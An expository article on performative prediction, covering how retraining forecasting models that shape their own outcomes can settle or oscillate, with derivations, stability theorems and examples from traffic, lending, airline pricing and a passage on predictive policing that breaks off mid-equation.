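# Retraining a forecasting model that influences what it forecasts: feedback, instability and how to prevent it

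## How refitting a forecast to the outcomes it influences creates a loop

Some forecasts change the thing they forecast. When a traffic app reports a long delay on a road, some drivers go another way and the delay shrinks. When a video platform predicts that visitors will watch a clip for a long time, it displays the clip more prominently, and they do watch it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that the deployed model changes the data later used to judge and train it. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance is a sentence, such as "I apologize", that performs an act instead of describing one.

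Operators usually retrain, or refit, such models by fitting them again on newer data and putting the new version into use. When the model is performative, the newer data already contain the effects of the older version, usually unmarked. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, give the example of a shop whose model predicts that an item will run out. The shop restocks early, the shortage never happens, and recorded sales stay flat. Anyone who later trains on those sales cannot tell naturally steady demand from a shortage that the forecast averted. Each refit can therefore carry some of the last forecast's error into the next, and under some conditions the error grows.

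### One road and one number

Suppose an app forecasts the rush-hour delay on a single road, in minutes. Write f for the forecast and y for the delay that drivers then meet, and suppose that a straight line connects the two:

y = a + b f

The constant a represents the effect of everything the forecast does not influence, such as the width of the road and the commuters who never check the forecast. The coefficient b is the feedback strength, or how much the outcome changes in response to a one-unit increase in the forecast. If b is −0.8, each extra minute of forecast delay turns away enough drivers to reduce the real delay by 0.8 minutes.

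A higher forecast lowers the outcome when b is negative (self-negating feedback) and raises it when b is positive (self-fulfilling feedback). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use traffic as their example of self-negating feedback and content recommendation as their example of self-fulfilling feedback. Lending forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

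Good evidence shows that a navigation app can change the traffic it reports on, although it concerns routes, not delay forecasts. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. On some days Google Maps used its usual routing, and on others it steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. Under 2% of observed trips received a different route, yet speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2% (the median estimate). A published delay that many drivers read could plausibly affect traffic too, but the experiment does not provide a value for b.

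### What one refit does

A deployment is a period in which one fitted version of the model is in use and influences outcomes. Deployments are a better unit of time for this subject than days. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year.

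During one deployment the app shows the forecast f, and the delay averages a + b f. Then the operator refits. A full refit replaces the model with the best fit to the training data. If those data are the delays from the latest deployment, and "best" means the smallest squared error, the best single number is simply their average. So the next forecast is

f(next) = a + b f

This rule is the retraining map, which takes the deployed model as input and returns the model produced by refitting on the data collected during its deployment. Hardt (2026) derives the same recursion in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, with β in place of b, for models that make a separate forecast for every combination of inputs. If an app makes a separate forecast for each of a thousand roads, its forecasts follow a thousand such recursions, each with its own a and b, as long as the forecast for one road doesn't affect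 delays on the others.

One forecast survives a refit unchanged. Setting f(next) equal to f and solving gives

f* = a / (1 − b)

This is the stable point, the model that retraining returns unchanged because it fits the data it induces. (At b = 1 no such point exists unless a is zero; the forecast just moves by a at every refit.) Subtracting the equation for f* from the recursion shows what happens to any other forecast:

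f(next) − f* = b (f − f*)

Each update multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable point by a factor called the multiplier, which here equals b. After n refits, the distance is the original times b to the power n, so the loop settles if the absolute value of b is below one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining a model with many parameters also converges if the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough.

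The multiplier equals b only under the arrangement just described. The operator could instead make a partial update, which moves the model only a fraction of the way to the best fit. The training window, the stretch of past data used in a refit, could also cover several deployments rather than just the last. Either choice changes how the error passes from one version to the next without changing b. If the road has more than one app, the relevant quantity is the total influence, L, the combined size of the effect that all the decision-makers' forecasts have on one outcome.

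### Four cases

Suppose the first forecast is 25 minutes and a is chosen so that the stable point is always 20. The forecast starts five minutes above it, and what happens next depends on b.

| b | a | First three forecasts | Course of the forecast | Error if the operator never refits (delay minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 36 | 25, 16, 23.2 | swings that shrink | −9 |
| −1.2 | 44 | 25, 14, 27.2 | swings that grow | −11 |
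| 0.8 | 4 | 25, 24, 23.2 | slow return to 20 | −1 |
| 1.2 | −4 | 25, 26, 27.2 | slow drift away from 20 | +1 |

When b is −0.8, the forecast of 25 minutes deters drivers and the actual delay is 16 minutes. The operator refits the forecast to 16, drivers return, and the delay rises to 23.2. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the one before, and after ten refits the forecast is about half a minute from 20.

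At −1.2, the swings grow with each refit because drivers respond so strongly that each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. The straight line cannot hold indefinitely, because by the ninth refit it would call for a delay below zero. If the delay simply stops at zero, the forecast ends up alternating permanently between 0 and 44 minutes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the risks of models that influence what they forecast, uses the term "model oscillation" for a related problem in classifiers, where the predicted class flips under continuous retraining.

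The positive cases are easier to picture in watch-time prediction than on a road, but the arithmetic is the same. The line describes the response near 20 minutes, so the negative a in the last row does not mean that a forecast of zero would produce a negative delay. At 0.8 the forecast moves slowly back towards the stable point, and at 1.2 it moves slowly away. Neither forecast swings, so an operator looking for erratic forecasts would find none. After two refits, both settling cases are at 23.2 and both unstable cases are at 27.2, because squaring b removes its sign. Someone who compared only every second version of the model could not tell self-negating from self-fulfilling feedback.

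### Why the refit closes the loop

Now suppose the operator fits the model once and never refits it, so the forecast stays at 25. In the basic theory the response has no memory, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that deploying the same model again produces the same distribution of outcomes. The delay is therefore a + 25b in every period. The size of the error is the forecast's distance from the stable point times (1 − b), as shown in the last column of the table. Even at b = −1.2, where refitting leads to ever larger swings, the error of the model that is never refitted stays at 11 minutes. The forecast still influences delays on the road, but those delays can change the forecast only if the operator refits the model.

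The same column shows that recorded error can mislead when judging these models. All four forecasts are five minutes from the stable point, but self-negating feedback raises the recorded error to 9 or 11 minutes, while self-fulfilling feedback lowers it to one. Xie and colleagues make the general point that a low error may mean either that the model has captured how the process works or that the system has steered the process towards the prediction.

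Outcomes can also feed back into a forecast through its input data, without any refitting. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) separates three stages in a model of a financial market. First, a new trading algorithm changes the orders at one auction. The resulting prices then enter the public history that all the algorithms read as input, which changes their forecasts even if every parameter stays fixed. Investors refit only in the third stage. In one calculation, the precision of new information in prices (how clearly they separate private news from unrelated trading) fell from 2.47 to 2.26 at first deployment, and retraining lowered it further to 2.07.

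Freezing a model's parameters prevents the loop only if the model's inputs also exclude the outcomes it influences. Suppose a crude version of the road app always forecasts that the next delay will equal the last one. It has nothing to refit, yet its forecasts follow f(next) = a + b f exactly. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) shows this kind of instability in a mathematical model of two parallel roads, where drivers choose a road using outdated travel times. The swings in traffic die out if the information is delayed by less than a critical amount, but with a longer delay they grow until both roads jam. This result comes from theory and simulation, not field data, and it involves no trained model.

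### Noise, and loops that are stable but still costly

A multiplier below one in size does not make the loop harmless. Real refits are noisy: the training data are finite, and some weeks have more rain or more accidents than others. Suppose each refit adds an independent random error with mean zero and variance s²:

f(next) = a + b f + noise

The noise from one refit does not vanish at the next. It passes through the loop with everything else, multiplied by b each time. Let v be the variance of the forecast once the process has run for long enough to forget its start. A refit turns v into b²v + s², and in the long run this must equal v again, so

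v = s² / (1 − b²)

At b = −0.5, the variance of the forecast is about 1.3 times s², which few operators would notice. At b = −0.9, it is about 5.3 times s². If the noise has a standard deviation of two minutes, the forecast's standard deviation is 2.3 minutes at b = −0.5 and 4.6 minutes at b = −0.9. Both loops are stable, and without noise both would settle at 20.

The sign of b doesn't affect this formula, but it does affect forecast error. If the noise comes from the road, the next forecast is the average delay that drivers met in this deployment. The error in each deployment therefore equals the change from one forecast to the next, and its variance is 2s²/(1 + b). An app that held its forecast at 20 would have an error variance of s². Refitting fully every time raises that to 4s² at b = −0.5 and to 20s² at b = −0.9. At b = +0.9 it is only about 1.05s², because each forecast tends to stay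 close to the last and the outcomes follow the forecasts. When feedback is strongly self-negating, refitting to noise therefore makes forecast errors much larger well before the swings begin to grow on their own.

### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

The question of whether a public forecast can come true is older than the question of how to retrain one. Morgenstern's *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928) argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any forecast with enough authority and reach, and their reactions would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) disagreed, as did Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts, published the same year. Their argument can be drawn on a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis.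 A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The proof requires only that the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast, but it doesn't show how to find such a forecast. Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) objects that forecasters could compute it only if they knew the whole response, including how far the public believes them. On the road with b = −1.2, for example, a self-consistent forecast of 20 minutes exists, but refitting moves away from it. Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in the first version of their paper, in 2020. They replaced the single public number with a model that makes individual predictions, and studied what happens when that model is retrained.

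### Stable does not mean best

That framework also distinguishes the stable point from the optimal point, which is the model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data is included. In the road example, with squared error and noise of a fixed size, both points are 20 minutes. In general they differ, and Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show why.

The coin's chance of heads depends on a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and on the model's parameter θ. The chance is ½ + μX + εθX, while the model forecasts ½ + θX. Here ε corresponds to b. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), which matches the formula for the road, but the optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model forecasts a 62.5% chance of heads, and heads comes up 62.5% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 66.7%, and heads comes up 63.3% of the time. The optimal model overstates the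 chance of heads, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because its forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

The difference is tiny here but need not be in general. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a case in which a predictor is stable and matches the outcomes it induces, but explains none of their variance and performs no better than any alternative in the comparison. Retraining cannot reveal this because it compares models only on data that the current model produced.

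### Changes the forecast did not cause

Delays also change for reasons unrelated to any app, such as roadworks, school holidays or a new housing estate. In research on data streams, concept drift means any change over time in the process that generates the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides it into performative drift, which the model induces, and intrinsic drift, which has other causes. The paper points out that standard drift detectors cannot distinguish between the two.

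In the road example, intrinsic drift is a change in a, and the loop works through b. Suppose roadworks raise the stable point from 20 to 30 minutes. If b is zero, the app is wrong by ten minutes once, the operator refits, and the next forecast is right. If b is −0.8, the forecast of 20 is followed by a delay of 38. The operator refits to 38, and the next delays are 23.6 and then 35.1, approaching 30 gradually. The roadworks caused the first error and the loop caused the later swings, but a log of delays would show a single disturbed stretch without separating the two effects. Freezing the forecast would end the swings but would not reverse the change in a that the roadworks caused.

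Retraining is the standard remedy for intrinsic drift, so rising errors give an operator a good reason to refit, but a strongly negative b is a good reason not to. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse this mixture of drift and feedback. They assume that a share α of the data comes from an outside source that the deployed model does not affect, and that the rest responds to the model. For a forecast like the road app's, the multiplier then becomes (1 − α)b. A response of −1.2 would be unstable alone, but if a quarter of the data comes from outside, the multiplier is −0.9 and the loop settles. However, the outside source may move, which moves the stable point too. Lee and Zrnic show that when the feedback is weak enough, the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant plus a multiple of the distance the stable point travels. Refitting therefore works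 well when the outside world changes slowly, but poorly when it changes sharply and often.

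## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

On a single road, retraining settles if b lies between −1 and 1. Most deployed models have many parameters and influence more than one number, so an operator has no single b to check. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of the condition that replaces the size of b with a ratio of three constants. These constants describe how much the model changes the data and how much changes in the data shift the best fit.

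### The theorem

The model's parameters are θ, and z is one data point, such as a trip with its road, hour and delay. Deploying model θ produces data with distribution D(θ). The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for model θ's error on z. The retraining map G takes θ to the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ).

Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

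The right-hand side contains the straight-line distance between two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Smoothness, β, limits how much the gradient of the loss (∇ℓ, its slope with respect to the parameters) changes when a data point changes:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β ‖z − z′‖

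Curvature, γ, is the least amount by which the loss bends upwards. Mathematicians call a loss with γ above zero strongly convex:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2) ‖θ − θ′‖²

The theorem states that for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

If the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below one, exactly one stable point exists, and after t refits the model's distance from it is at most ρ^t times the original distance.

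The proof starts with two deployed models, θ and θ′. Refitting each on the data it produced gives the models g and g′. The proof then uses the slope of the average loss at g′, in the direction of g, on each set of data.

1. On the data from θ, the best fit is g. Because the loss has curvature γ, it must fall as one moves from g′ towards g, with a slope of at least γ‖g − g′‖.
2. On the data from θ′, the best fit is g′ itself, so the loss cannot fall in any direction from there.
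3. The two slopes therefore differ by at least γ‖g − g′‖. Only the data can cause this difference. The data differ by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, and each unit of that changes the gradient by at most β, so the slopes differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

Hence γ‖g − g′‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem. The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem, under which a map that shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting point.

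### What the theorem means for the road

With squared error, (y − f)², the gradient is 2(f − y). It changes by two for each minute of change in either the delay or the forecast, so β and γ are both 2 and cancel, leaving ρ = ε. The delay moves by |b| minutes for each minute of forecast, so ρ = ε = |b|. The theorem uses only the size of b, so it gives the same bound for b = −0.8 as for b = 0.8. For an app with a thousand independent roads, ρ is the largest |b| among them, so one very responsive road removes the guarantee for the whole app even if the other 999 forecasts settle.

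When ρ reaches 1, repeated retraining is no longer guaranteed to settle. For example, if b is −1 and the stable point is 20 minutes, a forecast that starts at 25 alternates between 25 and 15 forever.

When ρ is just below one, retraining converges, but perhaps too slowly to be useful. Perdomo and colleagues show that coming within a distance δ of the stable point takes at most about ln(starting distance / δ) / (1 − ρ) refits. Shrinking an error of five minutes to half a minute therefore takes at most 12 refits at ρ = 0.8, but up to about 230 at ρ = 0.99. At 24 deployments a year, 230 refits would take almost ten years.

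The theorem also assumes that each refit uses the whole distribution, not a sample. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues required ρ below one half and guaranteed only that the model ends up within a distance δ of the stable point. The sample size in their guarantee grows as 1/(εδ) to the power m, where m is the number of values in a data point. With ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies the required sample by 2,048. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and later analyses of gradient methods avoided such growth.

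### A simulated lender

The same paper tests retraining on a simulated lender. The lender used logistic regression (a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) to predict default from ten features. The data covered 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted. After each deployment, the simulated applicants adjusted three features to lower their predicted risk: their use of existing credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. Each feature moved by ε times the weight the deployed model gave it. These adjustments did not change whether an applicant defaulted.

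Retraining converged within a few refits when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a smaller version with two features, the model oscillated when ε was large.

The theorem is conservative. The researchers added a penalty that gave the loss a curvature of 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem could guarantee convergence only for ε up to about 0.027. Of the values they tested, only 0.01 was small enough. The features had a standard deviation of one, so at ε = 0.01 a model weight of one moves an applicant's feature by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which a lender would hardly notice. The researchers also tested repeated gradient descent, which takes one small step per deployment instead of refitting fully. It converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met the theoretical condition for that method.

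The simulation confirms that retraining on realistic data can become unstable if applicants react strongly enough. It can't show how close real lenders are to that point, because the researchers chose the formula for the applicants' reactions.

### Why nobody can simply relax the condition

The theorem is conservative for many problems but exact for some. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem where it is exact. The data follow a normal distribution with mean εθ, and the loss is (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖². The best fit is β/γ times the mean of the data, so each refit multiplies θ by exactly ρ = εβ/γ. The stable point is zero, so the distance to it shrinks by this factor and no faster. A better rate would need stronger assumptions or a different training scheme, such as one that also uses data from earlier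 deployments.

Weak influence alone doesn't guarantee that retraining settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss has no curvature. The parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ with ε > 0, and the loss is yθ. For a fixed y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so unless y is zero, the lowest loss is at one end of the range. If θ starts positive, y is positive and refitting moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit moves θ to +1. The model keeps jumping between the two ends forever, however small ε is, even though θ = 0 is stable.

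This is difficult to apply to neural networks because their losses are generally not convex in the parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore restated the problem in terms of predictions. Squared error has curvature as a function of the prediction, whatever network produced it. Their condition again compares sensitivity with curvature. They also trained neural networks to stability on real data with a simulated response.

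This result requires a stricter assumption about the data. Sensitivity is now measured with the chi-squared divergence, which is finite only if every model produces data over the same range of values. The noiseless road violates this assumption, since a forecast of 25 minutes always produces one delay and a forecast of 16 always produces another. Convergence to a single set of predictions also requires that the network can represent any blend of two functions it can represent. Without this last condition, Mofakhami and colleagues guarantee only that retraining ends near a stable classifier.

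### What an exact description of the response adds

Since ρ allows for the worst way in which the data could move, someone who knows the form of the response can often say more. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for inputs x, such as a road and an hour, is s(x) + b f(x), where s(x) is the part that the model does not influence. Retraining with squared error then gives

f(next)(x) = s(x) + b f(x)

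This is the road recursion again, but Hardt shows that it holds however much deployment changes how often each input x occurs, as long as no inputs disappear entirely and no new ones appear. Deployment can change each input's weight in the average loss, but the best forecast for each input is still the average outcome for that input.

Suppose the app sends half of its users from a motorway to side streets. This would change the training data drastically, so ε may be large. The best forecast for the motorway at eight o'clock is still the average delay recorded there at that time. This argument requires a model flexible enough to fit each input separately. If the app published one number for all roads, that number would depend on the mix of trips.

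The simulated lender does not fit Hardt's assumption because its applicants changed their features, so the same number of credit lines indicated a different risk after each deployment.

Where the assumption holds, the signed value of b decides the outcome, as it does on the single road. Above 1, the forecasts run away and the stable point may not even make sense. If visitors would watch a video for four minutes without any promotion and b is 1.2, the stable forecast is 4 / (1 − 1.2), or −20 minutes. Retraining from any realistic forecast moves upwards until the response flattens out. (Hardt also shows that a suitable penalty on large forecasts makes such a loop settle.)

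Hardt's result extends to forecasts that affect one another's outcomes, with a matrix in place of b. Retraining then settles exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix has a size below one. For example, suppose each extra minute of forecast delay on a motorway diverts enough traffic to add two minutes on a side street, while each extra minute of forecast delay on the side street adds only 0.1 minutes on the motorway. If neither forecast affects its own road, a one-minute error in the motorway forecast becomes a two-minute error in the side-street forecast after one refit, and a 0.2-minute error in the motorway forecast after two. The eigenvalues are about ±0.45, so retraining settles, although ρ is 2 and the general theorem doesn't guarantee it. An operator who saw the largest error double after one refit could easily conclude, wrongly, that retraining was unstable.

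The influence b may also vary over time. If its size always stays below some number q less than one, the effect of the first forecast fades at least as fast as q to the power t. The forecasts may still not settle, because the value they approach can keep changing.

### Responses that jump

Sensitivity and the affine recursion both assume that a small change in the forecast causes a small change in the outcome, which does not hold when people act on a cutoff. Suppose a model forecasts the probability of some harm, and staff intervene whenever the forecast is at least ½. Suppose the intervention always works and the harm always happens without it. If the forecast is 1, staff intervene and the outcome is 0. The operator then refits the model to forecast 0, so staff do nothing and the outcome is 1. The next refit returns the forecast to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

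This example puts one from Perdomo and colleagues into words. It has no stable point because every forecast of at least ½ produces 0 and every lower forecast produces 1. In Grunberg and Modigliani's square, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it. No finite ε describes the response, because two forecasts on either side of ½ can be arbitrarily close and still produce opposite outcomes.

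Real cutoffs may be less sharp. If staff use different cutoffs, spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, the share of cases that end in harm falls steadily from 1 to 0 over that range. The curve is now continuous and crosses the diagonal at ½, so a stable forecast exists. But b is −10 at that point, and retraining that starts at 1 still alternates between 0 and 1. The operator could instead find the stable forecast by deploying the midpoint of a range, checking whether the observed share of harm is above or below it, and halving the range each time.

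### One stable model can be very hard to find

Halving the range works for one parameter, but it has no known efficient equivalent for many. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when ρ exceeds one, finding even an approximately stable model is in general PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is equally hard.

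A stable model does exist in these cases. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded range. But finding it becomes hard only slightly above the threshold. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the paper's scale, some problems with ρ at about 1.07 are already hard. Efficient algorithms still work in a narrow band closer to one.

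Anagnostides and colleagues found that the problem stays hard even with a squared-error loss and a response that is linear in the parameters. Their hard cases confine every parameter to the range from 0 to 1, so a solver has to work out which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Without those limits, the solver would normally only have to solve a system of linear equations.

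They also proved that any algorithm that learns about the response only through refits needs exponentially many in the worst case. This second result doesn't depend on any unproved belief about PPAD. The two results rule out a retraining schedule that always finds a single stable model quickly when feedback is strong, but they don't imply that a particular traffic app or lender faces a hard case.

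### Stable mixtures

Even if no single model is stable, a random mixture of several may be. The operator draws a model from the mixture at random for each prediction and pools the resulting data. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on that pool. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that ordinary learning algorithms produce such mixtures, however the population responds.

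This result concerns no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. The algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive. Gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is no-regret when the loss is convex. Refitting on all the data collected so far is no-regret when the convex loss also has curvature.

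The proof works because a no-regret guarantee holds whatever data arrive, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data. A population that reacts to forecasts is a special case of this. A uniform mixture of the models from T rounds therefore falls short of stability by the average regret, plus sampling noise that averages to zero.

In the cutoff example, fully refitting on only the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0, with a squared error of 1 every time. A constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of ¼ on the same outcomes, so an even mixture of 0 and 1 misses stability by ¾. If the operator refits on all past data instead, the forecasts are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. Their average error over the first 100 deployments is about 0.275, compared with 0.25 for the best constant forecast, so an even mixture of these 100 forecasts misses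 stability by only about 0.025.

Yet the outcomes in this example never settle. A forecast of ½ triggers the intervention and one of 0.49 does not, so the harm occurs in every second deployment, as it did under naive retraining. The guarantee covers only an average over all the rounds, so the latest model need not be stable, and both the models and the outcomes can keep swinging from one round to the next.

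The operator also cannot generally replace the mixture with its average. A fixed forecast of ½ would prevent every harm, so the next refit would move the forecast to 0. To keep the mixture, the operator must continue to draw models at random, so two people with identical records may receive different predictions.

Farina and Perdomo show in their paper on minimal deployments that averaging does work if the loss has curvature and ρ is at most one. Under these conditions, averaging the parameters in a mixture that is stable in a slightly stronger sense gives a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate for ever.

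The method in that paper also needs fewer deployments. Without curvature, the shortfall of a no-regret mixture after T deployments shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 deployments. The new method repeatedly deploys a model, measures the gradient of the loss on the data the model induced, and uses the gradient to rule out part of the remaining parameter range. At the end, it calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. The number of deployments is roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of one over the tolerance. That is about 90 for 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A thousand parameters still require several thousand deployments, and Farina and Perdomo prove that when the tolerance is very small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

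The results for mixtures remove the limit on how strongly a model may influence its data, but they still require a convex loss, so they do not cover neural networks trained in the usual way. The same paper gives a non-convex loss, 1 − (z − θ)², and a response for which every possible mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

On the road, the stable and optimal points coincided only because the noise had a fixed size. Suppose instead that b is −0.8, the stable forecast is 20 minutes, and the variance of the delay is 30 at that forecast. Each extra minute of forecast lowers the variance by 6, because it keeps drivers away and an emptier road is more predictable. The expected squared error is then

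(1 − b)² (f − 20)² + 30 − 6 (f − 20)

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the average delay, and the rest is the variance. The sum is lowest when f − 20 equals 6 / (2 × 1.8²), or about 0.93, so the optimal forecast is about 20.93 minutes. The average delay is then 19.26 minutes, which the app overstates by 1.67 minutes. The expected squared error is 27.2, compared with 30 at the stable point. An operator who deployed the optimal forecast and then refitted the model would get a forecast of 19.26 minutes, and further refits would lead back to 20.

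The gap between the stable and optimal models can be much larger under self-fulfilling feedback. In the biased-coin example, where the model forecasts ½ + θX, the two had almost the same error at b = 0.2. At b = 0.6, which is still low enough for retraining to settle, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads when X = +1. Heads comes up 75% of the time, and the expected squared error is 0.1875. But the error keeps falling as θ rises until the forecast reaches 100%, where heads comes up 90% of the time and the error is 0.10.

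Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable and an optimal point is at most 2Kε/γ, where K is the largest possible change in the loss per unit change in the data. For the coin, this limit equals b if θ stays between 0 and ½, which keeps the forecasts valid probabilities. At b = 0.2 the limit on the gap in θ is 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.04. At b = 0.6 the limit is wider than the whole range of θ, so it does not restrict the gap. A stable model is therefore guaranteed to be near the optimal one only when the feedback is weak relative to the curvature.

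The cutoff example has an optimal point but no stable point. A constant forecast of ½ has an error of ¼, lower than any other constant forecast, and it prevents every harm even though it puts the chance of harm at 50%.

The optimal model is not always the better one to deploy, because its lower error can come from changing the outcomes rather than forecasting them more accurately. A lender that minimises this error could favour forecasts that push some borrowers towards near-certain default.

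## How the trouble shows in pricing, policing, medicine and experiments

The people who run a retrained model see a log of forecasts and outcomes, but not b or the stable point. In that log, a feedback loop can easily look like an ordinary change in the world, such as customers becoming thriftier or a drug thought to be dangerous turning out to be safe.

### Airline seats

An airline that sells identical seats at a full fare and a discount fare must decide how many to hold back for full-fare customers. Airlines call this number the protection level. Under the standard method, Littlewood's rule, the airline holds back seats until the chance of selling one more at full fare drops to the discount fare divided by the full fare. The airline estimates that chance from a forecast of full-fare demand, which it refits to past full-fare sales.

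The trouble comes from customers who would pay the full fare but take a discount seat if they find one. A low forecast of full-fare demand makes the airline release more discount seats. These customers buy them, full-fare sales fall, and the next refit lowers the forecast again. Full-fare sales, protection levels (the number of seats held back for full-fare customers) and revenue all keep falling, a process that Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analyse in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006).

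Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, works through a version small enough to check by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and every flight attracts 50 customers. All of them would pay 400, but they take the discount fare of 100 if it is available. If the airline protects f seats, it sells the other 60 − f at a discount, and the customers who are left pay the full fare. For f between 10 and 60, full-fare sales are therefore

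y = 50 − (60 − f) = f − 10

So b is 1 and a is −10. The feedback is self-fulfilling, and no forecast above zero is stable. An airline that refitted only to the last flight would cut its forecast by ten seats after each flight and reach zero after six. Eijken's airline uses the records of all past flights, so its protection level falls more slowly. It starts at all 60 seats and drops to 40 by flight 5, 30 by flight 17, 20 by flight 65 and 10 by flight 257. By then 50 discount seats are on sale, enough for everyone, and revenue has fallen from 20,000 to 5,000 per flight. Each ten-seat drop takes about four times as long as the one before, because with these fares the rule lowers the protection level only once three quarters of the recorded flights show the lower value.

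A manager would struggle to recognise this loop. Every flight carries 50 passengers, and full-fare sales are never more than ten below the protection level. Full-fare sales fall in steps, with flat stretches of up to 192 flights before revenue reaches its minimum, as if customers were slowly becoming less willing to pay. Better records of the customers the airline turns away wouldn't help, because Eijken's manager already observes every customer. The manager's mistake is to treat full-fare sales as a measure of demand that doesn't depend on how many discount seats are on offer.

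When b is positive, the protection level can drift up or down. With 70 customers instead of 50, the equation becomes y = f + 10, and the protection level rises until the airline reserves the whole plane for full fares. That is the best policy in this case, although the airline is still using the same wrong model.

The spiral also occurs when demand is random. In an earlier short version of the 2006 paper, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats and a discount fare of 70% of the full fare. On average, 50 customers wanted only discount seats, 50 were flexible and 50 wanted only full-fare seats, arriving in that order. The best protection level was 95, but the manager wrongly assumed that no customers were flexible, which gave a level of 70. With average arrivals, a manager who kept that level would earn about 91 full fares per flight. Updating from sales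 instead drove the protection level down to its worst possible value, where nearly every seat sells at a discount and the flight earns about 70 full fares. They also give limit theorems with conditions under which protection levels converge, often downwards. They say some practitioners know about the effect, but their numbers come from simulation, not airline records.

Shops can have a similar spiral with a different cause. When an item sells out, recorded sales understate demand, so the refitted forecast leads the shop to stock less and run out more often. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) reproduces this decline in simulated stock levels, but calls it unrealistic because any inventory manager would override the forecast. The same caution applies to the airline simulations, which assume that nobody notices for hundreds of flights.

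### Patrols and crime records

In predictive policing, a program forecasts where crime will occur and the police send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) simplifies this to one officer and two regions. Each day the officer visits one region, chosen at random with probability proportional to its recorded incidents. The officer discovers crime there at the region's true rate and adds it to the record, while nothing is added for the other region. The updated record then determines the next day's probabilities.

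Let f be the share of patrols that go to A, and let the true crime rates be λ_A and λ_B. Region A's expected share of the new records is

y = f λ_A / (f λ_A + (1 − f) λ_B)

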